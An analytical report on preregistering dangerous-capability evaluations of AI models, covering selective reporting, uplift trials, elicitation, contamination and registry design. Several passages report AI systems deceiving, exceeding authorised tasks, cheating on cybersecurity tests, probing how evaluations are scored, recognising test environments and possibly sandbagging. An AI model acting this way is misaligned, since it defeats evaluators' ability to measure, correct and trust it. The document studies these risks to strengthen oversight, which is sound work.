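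Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its report. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, though Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. The version of the report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on June 27. Google had delayed disclosure rather than changed its plan, but the effect on outsiders was similar during the intervening weeks.

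### Which version of the model

A developer can also keep every test the same and choose which version of the model to report. The best-known evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks, where developers want high scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several private versions on the site and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

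If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities could get the same advantage by reporting the lowest score. McCaslin and colleagues, who cite the study, think similar problems might arise in safety testing but don't claim that any have. In their standard, they ask developers to name the exact versions tested and the number of runs, which would make selective reporting harder to hide.

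Developers also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses every dangerous question will score close to zero, even if it could answer them all correctly with the safeguards off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. Google reported dangerous capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining how low, and didn't report results with the safeguards on. OpenAI compared o1 with and without safeguards. Meta published only one sentence about its chemical and biological testing of Llama 3.1.

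Outside testers can now get broader access than in early 2025, when they mostly had access only to models with safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested the same underlying model in several configurations, including one with no biological safeguards. The versions with full production safeguards always refused the dangerous requests, but an early version rarely did, a weakness that testing only the finished product would have missed.

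### A model that OpenAI held back

A developer may act on a bad result rather than explain it away. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

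This must have been expensive, and it is good evidence that a test can stop a release. OpenAI had partly prepared for such a case. Its system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before the company uses it widely as a coding agent. Four weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Its alignment tests include whether the model respects warnings and declines to exploit a honeypot, an opportunity to cheat that testers plant.

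One decision about alignment doesn't show how a developer would treat an inconvenient score on a bioweapons test. The decision also points to a gap in the public evidence, because developers normally publish a model report when they release a model, and a model that fails badly enough to be held back may never get one. In medicine, unpublished failures made drugs look better than they were. A shelved model harms no customers, but researchers who see only reports on released models will underestimate how often tests find something wrong, and will have few failures to help them learn which tests work.

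## AI evaluations that have been preregistered

Some researchers outside the large AI companies have begun to preregister evaluations of AI models. Because they volunteered, they probably keep to their plans better than people required to register would. They still had to change their plans, and the changes they disclosed give some idea of the problems a developer would face.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

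According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such help to succeed in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this, run by the research group Active Site.

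The study had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent).

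The team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website that time-stamps research plans, before participants started work. It registered a fuller statistical plan later, while the researchers still didn't know who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using public random numbers from a US government source, drawn at times the team had also registered. Anyone can therefore check that nobody repeated the draw until it gave convenient groups.

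Hong and colleagues disclose several changes to the plan.

| Change | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Added an easier pass mark for the practice task, measuring small volumes of liquid | Day 2 | Few people were passing, and they needed to pass to move on |
| Cut the DNA required in the assembly task from 5 micrograms to 1 | Before anyone submitted a sample | The kit's capacity was too low |
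| Replaced the planned significance test with one suited to small counts | After the trial began, before unblinding | Too few people succeeded |
| Cut the amount of virus required to a fifth | After the trial ended, before unblinding | Participants had received too little DNA to reach the original mark |

The last change altered part of the primary outcome after all the data were in, which would be alarming in most studies. Here, two couriers with no role in the analysis had collected the samples and mixed the groups together, so the people setting the new mark couldn't easily have picked one that favoured either group. The trialists who answered COMPare about their blood pressure study had a similar defence. It can work for an uplift study because the researchers don't need to know which group had the model.

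The plan also handled the predictable release of new models well. The AI group could use any model from the three companies, so participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out during the trial, and the team didn't have to change its definition of the treatment.

These are only the changes the team disclosed. Finding any others would require comparing the paper with both registrations item by item, as Claesen and colleagues did for psychology.

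### A null result that could hide a doubling

The trial had much less statistical power than its planners intended. They expected 18.8 percent of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and chose a sample size that would give 90 percent power to detect that difference. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, expecting 12 and 27 percent. Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

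The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The team had registered a one-sided test of whether the AI group did better, rather than an equivalence test.

An equivalence test would have needed a limit, and there is some evidence on where to set it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. The trial's interval excludes a fivefold uplift, so an equivalence test with that limit would have succeeded, though it would have failed with a limit of two.

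Because so few people finished, the researchers turned to unregistered analyses. They fitted several statistical models that pooled the five tasks, and chose one by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. They used it to estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The abstract reports this figure, clearly labelled as post hoc, alongside the null result. This is a reasonable use of the data, but the interval includes the possibilities that AI has no effect and that it makes success less likely.

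Active Site's announcement, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports the null result and then points to a "positive trend", with the AI group doing better at 16 of 17 steps. The paper gives the count as 21 of 22. These counts are weaker evidence than they look because the steps are far from independent. Nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, so if a few more people in the AI group started a task, that group would tend to lead at every later step. Gary Marcus's coin-toss argument about OpenAI's study also treated related results as independent.

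The cell-growing task, a registered secondary outcome, gives stronger evidence of uplift. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The team decided not to correct for testing four secondary outcomes, because each task is a separate skill. If it had used the Bonferroni correction, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study, the significance threshold would have been 0.0125, and neither difference in success rates would have met it. For a safety study, not correcting seems the better choice.

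### Two more flexible uplift studies

At about the same time, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The difference from the laboratory trial probably comes mostly from the tasks. On a computer the model can do much of the work itself, and in this study the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI.

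The design was also looser. Zhang and colleagues don't mention registering the study, and they changed it while it was running. They added Claude Opus 4 halfway through, and they stopped collecting answers on one set of questions early because some participants had found the questions online. They disclosed both changes, and the people collecting the data didn't see any results until the end, which removes some of the temptation that registration is meant to guard against. Choices like these could easily move a result near a threshold to the other side, though they could hardly produce a fourfold difference.

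The results of the small Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, can be summarised in very different ways. Ten laboratory employees tried to get bacteria to make a protein, five with AI and five without. On the first attempt, three succeeded with AI and one without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. (The paper's description of the group without AI, one success and then one more, adds up to two.) The success rate with AI was therefore either three times the rate without it or a third higher, depending on which attempt counts. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Naming the main outcome beforehand would have told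 readers which comparison to look at, though the sample would still have been too small.

### Registering before the model exists

Uplift studies take so long that the models in them are often out of date by the time anybody reads the results. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-participant trial for the UK's AI Security Institute that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. A separate RAND publication, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, shows how much can change in that time. Novices and technically skilled people had found its harder hacking challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but people with no cybersecurity expertise can now solve all of them using AI agents.

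One way to keep up with new models is to register the plan before the next one comes out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for a different problem, p-hacking in research that uses AI models to classify text. Many researchers now use models this way, and they can reword the prompt or change the settings until the classifications support their hypothesis. Ordinary preregistration doesn't prevent this, because researchers can try everything privately on an available model before registering. Under the proposed protocol, they settle the procedure on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model to be released.

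To test the idea, they used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before any public chatbot could have written them. In the other, the model judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. It did this for 100 pairs of days, and the second day had fewer calories in about half of them. They tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per request. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

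They ran this on 14 existing models and registered the protocol on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the model released just before the registration, six failed on Grok 4.20. Five more eligible models followed. Across all 20 models, hacks failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

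The study had a small deviation of its own. It used GPT-5.4, which was released just before the registration but wasn't on the plan's list of existing models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and write that it has no bearing on the main test, but all seven hacks in that test came from GPT-5.4. Their published scores show that GPT-5.3 Chat, the newest model on the list, would have produced five hacks, none of which worked on Grok. The deviation therefore made their protocol look slightly worse, which nobody could reasonably suspect them of intending.

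The 53 percent threshold is a bigger problem, and it was in the plan from the start. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31 percent of the time. A hack that worked on one model would therefore fail on the next about 69 percent of the time by chance, which is close to the 73 percent they observed. They point out that a result would have to reach 59 percent to be statistically significant, and only two of the diary results did. They chose the lower threshold to pick up small shifts, but much of what the diary task measured may have been noise as a result, and registering the threshold did not prevent that.

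Their best evidence for committing in advance is that four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one of the 11 configurations. Grok 4.20 did so in five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration. A researcher who waited for a newer model without registering anything could have searched again and found a hack that worked.

Dangerous capability evaluations could use the same protocol, and it needn't cause much delay. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. But a developer trains the next model and decides which version to test, while a researcher who classifies food diaries has no control over it. The developer would therefore need an eligibility rule precise enough for an outsider to apply. The rule would also have to treat failures differently.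 Thomas and colleagues registered a rule that dropped any model whose answers were mostly unusable, so they had to exclude Gemini 3.5 Flash from the diary task. That rule is sensible for measuring calories, but in a test for bioweapons knowledge it would drop a model that refused to answer, when that model should be tested with its safeguards off.

### A plan locked in code

Zhang (2026) preregistered the plan for *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* in the version history of a software project. Zhang asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds from plain descriptions. In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration.

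Before collecting any data for a world, Zhang put the predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into a single file. Zhang computed the file's *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character, and tagged that version in git, a program that records changes to a set of files. An automatic check recalculated the hash whenever anyone changed the project.

Preregistering in a git repository suits AI evaluations because most of the procedure is already code. A file containing the prompts and scripts leaves much less room for the vagueness that Heirene and colleagues found in gambling research. However, the repository's owner can rewrite its history and change the dates, so outsiders need a copy that someone else received at the time. A developer could get the same benefit without revealing a sensitive test by publishing only the file's hash and showing the file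 to an auditor later.

Zhang used two AI models as judges. Under the registered plan, a person would check their disputed verdicts if they disagreed on more than 25 percent of answers, and they did so in all three worlds. Because the predictions were also registered, readers can see that one of them was wrong. Zhang had expected the most common error in the hardest world to be inventing a hidden quantity such as energy, but this accounted for only one of eight failures at the first stage.

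In two of the three worlds, however, the headline results come from a later round. In the world with the altered law of force, GPT-5.5 found the right rules in the first round, but every attempt failed the criteria because the rules were presented in a disorganised way. Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, and more attempts passed. Each round had its own locked file, and Zhang states which results came from which round, so the change was disclosed. But a researcher who locks each round separately can still run several and lead with the best results.

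In a dangerous capability evaluation, this change would have been welcome, because elicitation is meant to raise the score. But a developer that wanted a low score could lead its report with the round that used the weaker prompt, and every file would still match its hash.

### An audit that lists its deviations

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) registered an audit of how outdated the models in academic AI evaluations are. They searched 112,303 papers and kept 18,574 that tested AI models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the leading model of the time on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

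The paper includes a register of deviations, similar to the table that Willroth and Atherton recommend. In one entry, the auditors say they had planned to have GPT-5.4 mini read the papers but switched to a DeepSeek model, partly because it cost about 7 percent as much. The switch could have affected the results, because the reading model was used to select papers and identify which AI models each one had tested. The auditors therefore compared the DeepSeek model's answers with those of other models, and found fairly good agreement with Claude Opus on the judgements that mattered most.

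Registration was most useful for a detail few readers would notice, the rule for estimating when researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text available gave this date, so the auditors usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. This doesn't necessarily mean the rule is wrong, because researchers who report their dates may also be more careful to use recent models. But if the auditors hadn't registered the rule, a sceptic could fairly ask whether they had picked one that made the problem look worse.

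The timing of the registration is less reassuring. Gringras and Salahshoor write in their methods section that it was time-stamped before they posted the manuscript online. It would be more useful to know whether it came before the first results, because a plan registered months before a manuscript is posted can still come after the analysis.

Their findings also suggest that a plan for an AI evaluation should start with basic details. Of the full-text papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2 percent reported whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. An auditor couldn't check a claim about elicitation in the other papers.

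### Researchers with no model to release

These studies show that researchers can register anything from an eight-week laboratory trial to a set of prompts for a model that doesn't exist yet. They provide much less evidence about developers, because none of the researchers was deciding whether to release a product. The laboratory trial had the closest ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund it and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. It is sensible to have a board check whether a biology study is safe to publish, but a developer could also use such a board to keep a bad result private.

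A developer might also have handled the trial's thresholds differently. Hong's team found that its threshold for producing the virus was too hard to meet with the materials it had supplied, so it lowered the threshold, which could only increase the number of successes. A developer hoping for a null result would have had little reason to make that correction, since it could have followed its registered plan exactly and reported that almost nobody succeeded.

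## Measurement problems that registration does not solve

A developer can register a sound statistical test, follow it exactly and still clear a dangerous model. Suppose the earlier test, of whether a model solves fewer than 60 percent of a set of tasks, is applied to a model that could solve 65 percent with good tools but solves only 50 percent with the tools in the registered plan. The model would pass 62 percent of the time with 100 tasks and 99 percent of the time with 400. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, so if the plan lowers the model's score below the threshold, more data make the wrong verdict more likely.

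### Weak elicitation

Evaluators often stop a model while it is still making progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave the models much larger token budgets than published evaluations usually do. On five of the benchmarks, they also compared each model's first answer with its results when it could keep submitting new ones.

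| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
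| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some improvements twice. The last column also overstates the models' abilities, because a run usually counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later changed it. Extra guesses are valuable to somebody using a model to break into a computer, who can see which attempt works, but much less valuable to somebody who would need months in a laboratory to check each one.

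On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A token budget large enough for one model may also be too small for its successor. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A developer that reused an old plan's budget to keep its results comparable would therefore tend to underestimate the new model by more than the old one.

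Better tools can make an even bigger difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of one type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model a better *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and 100 percent over several attempts. An evaluator who had registered the original set-up and followed it would have reported 5 percent.

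Large performance gaps still turn up, though models newer than GPT-4 Turbo may need less help from a scaffold. *Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026) tests whether models can work out causes by running experiments. One model solved 17 percent of the problems exactly, and 78 percent when its budget was 125 times larger. In another part of the study, three models that had run no controlled experiments began running them when given a written five-step procedure.

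Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 METR finding that elicitation affected performance on some tasks much more than the choice of model version did. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

Evaluators can't write all of this down beforehand, because they learn what a model needs by watching it fail, and what works on one model may not work on the next. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real use by asking them questions about each transcript. Questions that worked well for one model could be little better than guessing for another. Using the same questions for every model understated this ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

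A plan that fixes the exact prompts and tools can make a false negative more likely, because an evaluator's job in elicitation includes changing the procedure after a disappointing result. In psychology, making such a change is one of the abuses that registration is supposed to prevent.

### Fixing the effort instead of the script

A plan can still commit the evaluator to searching for a good way to elicit a capability without specifying the method in advance. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, describes a similar approach. The institute preregisters its tests, partly by drafting the report before it gets access to the model. The plan covers the tasks, human comparisons, scoring and analysis. It also contains guidelines for elicitation, but leaves out the final prompts, tools and settings.

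Guidelines alone would let a developer give up early, so its plan should also set a minimum effort and a rule for when to stop. The minimum, which evaluators could exceed, could include a number of tokens, attempts and days of expert work, as well as methods that evaluators must try, such as further training.

A developer could adapt its stopping rule from the test that McFadyen and colleagues used to decide whether a model's score had levelled off. They compared the score at the full budget with the score at half the budget, and checked whether the model was still gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. In the hacking challenges, with 71 tasks and five runs of each, two extra successes in the last doubling would count as continued progress. This makes the rule rather sensitive to luck, so a real plan might need more tasks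 or a looser rule. But all ten models were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens, so a developer that had registered this rule would have had to continue or admit that it hadn't found where the scores level off.

However, a model may not have reached its limit when its scores level off. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped, yet repeated submissions added 14 points. A stopping rule should therefore apply to each method separately, and even then someone may later invent a better scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but never that this is its maximum. This seems right as a matter of logic, though a long search that finds nothing is still better evidence than a short one.

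A plan could specify every step of the search that Li and colleagues used to choose their questions, before anyone has seen the model. They wrote 20 candidate questions and, for each model, tried every combination of up to five, nearly 22,000 in all, on a fifth of the transcripts. They then used the best combination for that model. In a check on four models, the chosen questions did at least about as well as the old fixed set on transcripts the search hadn't used. Most elicitation is harder to specify this way, because nobody can list all the useful prompts and tools in advance.

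Developers could fairly object that if evaluators try hundreds of prompts on the tasks used for the final score, some will work by luck and the score will be too high. Using separate tasks for the search and the final test also answers this objection, and AISI separates them for this reason. The final test then keeps its stated error rate however long the search takes.

Fixing the effort also takes care. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) sets a unit budget for each type of task and hard caps on quantities such as tokens and tool calls, then multiplies all of them when it allows a model more effort. It also has a section on changes made "after sealing". A provider's limits meant that one model could use at most three of the four units that one procedure nominally allowed. A developer should therefore report both the effort it planned and the effort it spent.

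The biggest weakness of a minimum is that a company in a hurry may do no more than it requires. Registration helps mainly by letting outsiders see the minimum and object if it is too low.

### Tests in the training data

*Contamination* happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for it in four open models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In one HumanEval problem, it also copied a typo.

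When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. Two of the others lost no more than 1.5 points. This correction is deliberately harsh. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to about 4 percent, though it could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them.

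Scoring rules may leak too. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task that involved writing four-part harmony in the style of Bach, it included vocal ranges that were in the hidden grading rules but not in the task. A musician might guess these ranges from a textbook, so this example isn't conclusive. But Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. An earlier study also found that the newer model kept following one such rule after the task was edited to contradict it.

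None of these was a weapons test. In a weapons test, leaked answers would normally raise the score and make a model look more dangerous than it is. That mistake is safer than underestimating the danger, but it gives a developer a reason to dismiss a high score. Registration can help by settling beforehand how to look for leaks and what to do with leaked tasks. In the earlier example, the model passed only after the developer removed ten such tasks.

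Publishing the tasks with the plan would make contamination worse. A developer can avoid this by filing the plan confidentially or publishing only its hash. Even if a published plan leaves out the tasks, a later model could learn from it which abilities the developer is looking for and what a high score would lead to.

Evaluators have good reason to keep scoring details private as well. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's August 2026 finding that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored.

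Secrecy won't prevent every distorted score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat in some of the institute's cybersecurity tests. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes results. A plan can require this review and specify how to score a run in which the model cheated.

### Test awareness and deliberate underperformance

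A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Li and colleagues found that 12 models could tell test transcripts from real use, with scores of 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they examined. But they asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model would consider the possibility of a test unprompted.

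Models seldom mention that they might be in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed signs of test awareness in their written reasoning less than 5 percent of the time in every condition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found no sign of it in at least 93.9 percent of outputs from each of six open models. But the researchers could also distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by looking at the models' internal activity, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test.

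The low rate of visible awareness also depends on how it is graded. Heidari and colleagues had an AI model grade the outputs from 0 to 3 and told it to choose the lower grade when in doubt. For the trained versions of two of the models, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, only about 3 to 6 percent of outputs scored above zero. When they regraded the outputs from 0 to 100, more than half scored above zero. A developer that plans to report test awareness should therefore register the grading scale too.

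Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found little effect on benchmark results in open models, and one by Aranguri and Bloom in which awareness made a model refuse more requests. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

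The most worrying risk in a capability test is that a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. So far there is little sign of this happening unprompted. AISI searched its past test runs and found no evidence of sandbagging, though it did find some test awareness and evasive refusals. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models for a related behaviour, hiding a goal during tests, and none did it reliably. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) considers current models unlikely to escape basic monitoring, but warns that the monitoring methods are fragile.

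On this evidence, cheating to raise a score is more common than deliberately lowering one. But cheating leaves traces in a transcript, while a deliberate failure can look like an ordinary one, especially if nobody knows what the model can do. Further training may draw out a hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of the ability, which people can't supply if it exceeds their own.

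Registration does almost nothing about models that deliberately fail evaluations. A statistical test counts a deliberate failure like any other, and a published plan could make the evaluation easier for a model to recognise. Keeping the plan private only partly helps, because the test environment may also contain clues. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures.

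### Proxies that don't track harm

A test that measures the wrong thing may give a misleading result even if the model tries its best and the test is new to it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart explain that failing a proxy task is reassuring only if the harmful task requires the same ability. Otherwise, a model that fails the proxy may still be able to do the harmful task another way.

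The two biology studies from early 2026 show that results on a proxy can differ greatly from results in the real activity. Zhang and colleagues reported that AI raised novices' accuracy on a computer from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (Their figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.) In the laboratory trial, AI made no clear difference to how many people finished the core tasks.

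Hong and colleagues give some reasons for the weak result in the laboratory. Models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Here the computer tasks would have exaggerated the danger, but a proxy can also understate it. The choice of proxy matters even within one study. The novices in Zhang's study did far better with AI on most benchmarks, but on one that required long answers about virology they scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. A developer that could choose its main benchmark after seeing the results could report either a large effect or none. Registration prevents that choice, but it can't show which benchmark is the better proxy for real harm.

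A test's format can also mislead, as it did when o3 and o1 got the same score on the easier version of a virology test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that relying on multiple-choice questions will make risk assessments inaccurate, though it leaves tests of weapons knowledge to future work.

A bad proxy does the most damage when it determines whether further testing happens. AISI described a system in which quick automated tests come first, and worrying or surprising results trigger expert testing and sometimes human studies. This saves a lot of time, but if the quick tests miss a danger, the slower ones may never happen. AISI calls it an open question how far results from one level of testing can substitute for results from the next. A plan can set the score that triggers further testing in advance, but checking whether that score is right still requires running the slower tests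 on some models that passed the quick ones.

Registration can at least expose a poor proxy if researchers write down what they expect the proxy to predict. The laboratory trial's planners and the outside forecasters both expected far more people with AI to finish the core tasks than actually did. The internet group also did much worse than expected, so part of the error was underestimating how hard the work was for any beginner. Without the forecasts, people could easily have said afterwards that everyone had known this.

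## How to design a registration scheme for dangerous capability evaluations

A registry for dangerous capability evaluations would have to work for developers who train the model, run the tests and decide what to release. It would need eight features, each addressing a known way such a test can go wrong. The evidence that these features work ranges from fairly strong to almost nonexistent.

| Feature | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
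|---|---|---|
| A form with direct questions | Plans too vague to check | Fair: structured forms produced more specific plans, but researchers had chosen their own form |
| Numerical rules for clearing and flagging a model | Picking a verdict after seeing the score | Strong for error rates, which follow from the arithmetic |
| A minimum elicitation effort and a stopping rule | False negatives from half-hearted testing | Strong that effort changes scores; none yet on whether a registered minimum increases effort |
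| A positive control | A faulty test that would miss the capability | Mostly logic and long use in laboratories |
| A log of every run | Reporting only the convenient run or version | Indirect, from companies that tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena |
| A named outsider who compares plan, logs and report | Undisclosed deviations | Modest: authors fully addressed about half of one such reviewer's comments, in a study with no control group |
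| A deviation table | Changes that readers can't judge | Weak: nobody seems to have tested whether it increases disclosure |
| Publication whatever the result | Missing or rewritten bad news | Fairly strong, from registered reports and the legal duty to post drug trial results |

Developers should file a registration for every capability threshold in their framework, because if they could choose which tests to register, they might register only the ones they expected to go well.

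### What the plan should contain

The form should have a separate question for each choice, because structured forms have improved plans mostly on the topics they cover. For an AI model, these choices include the exact version, whether its safeguards are on, and how to score a refusal, a crash or a leaked task. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that don't state the model version, its level of capability and, where relevant, whether it was reasoning at length. They estimate that stating these details takes about two sentences. In a registration, the same details would let an outsider notice if the developer later swapped models.

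The plan also needs two score thresholds. The developer clears the model only if it scores at or below the first, a strict passing mark of the kind calculated earlier. A score at or above the second flags the model as dangerous. Flagging a model needs less proof than clearing it, so the second threshold can be the limit itself. A model that scores between the two stays uncleared, and the developer treats it as dangerous until a better test settles whether it is.

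Developers usually have several tests for one threshold and can easily combine them. Suppose a developer clears a model only if it passes all three of its tests, and each test wrongly passes a dangerous model at most 5 percent of the time. A model that is over the limit on even one test has to pass that test to be cleared, so the overall risk of wrongly clearing it is still at most 5 percent. The developer doesn't need the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in its 2024 study. However, requiring a model to pass every test causes more false alarms. A safe model that passes each test 98 percent of the time would pass all three only 94 percent of the time, if the tests are independent.

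The plan should state the minimum elicitation the evaluators will do and when they may stop. If they run out of time or money while the model's performance is still improving, they can report a dangerous capability but can't rule one out.

Developers should also tune their prompts and tools on tasks that aren't in the final test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments, suggests starting with two to five tasks for exploration. As a rule of thumb, it then allots 70 to 80 percent of tasks to tuning and 20 to 30 percent to the final test. With 500 tasks, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final test, which is often too few to show that a safe model is safe. A developer would do better to first work out how many tasks the final test needs, then tune on the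 rest.

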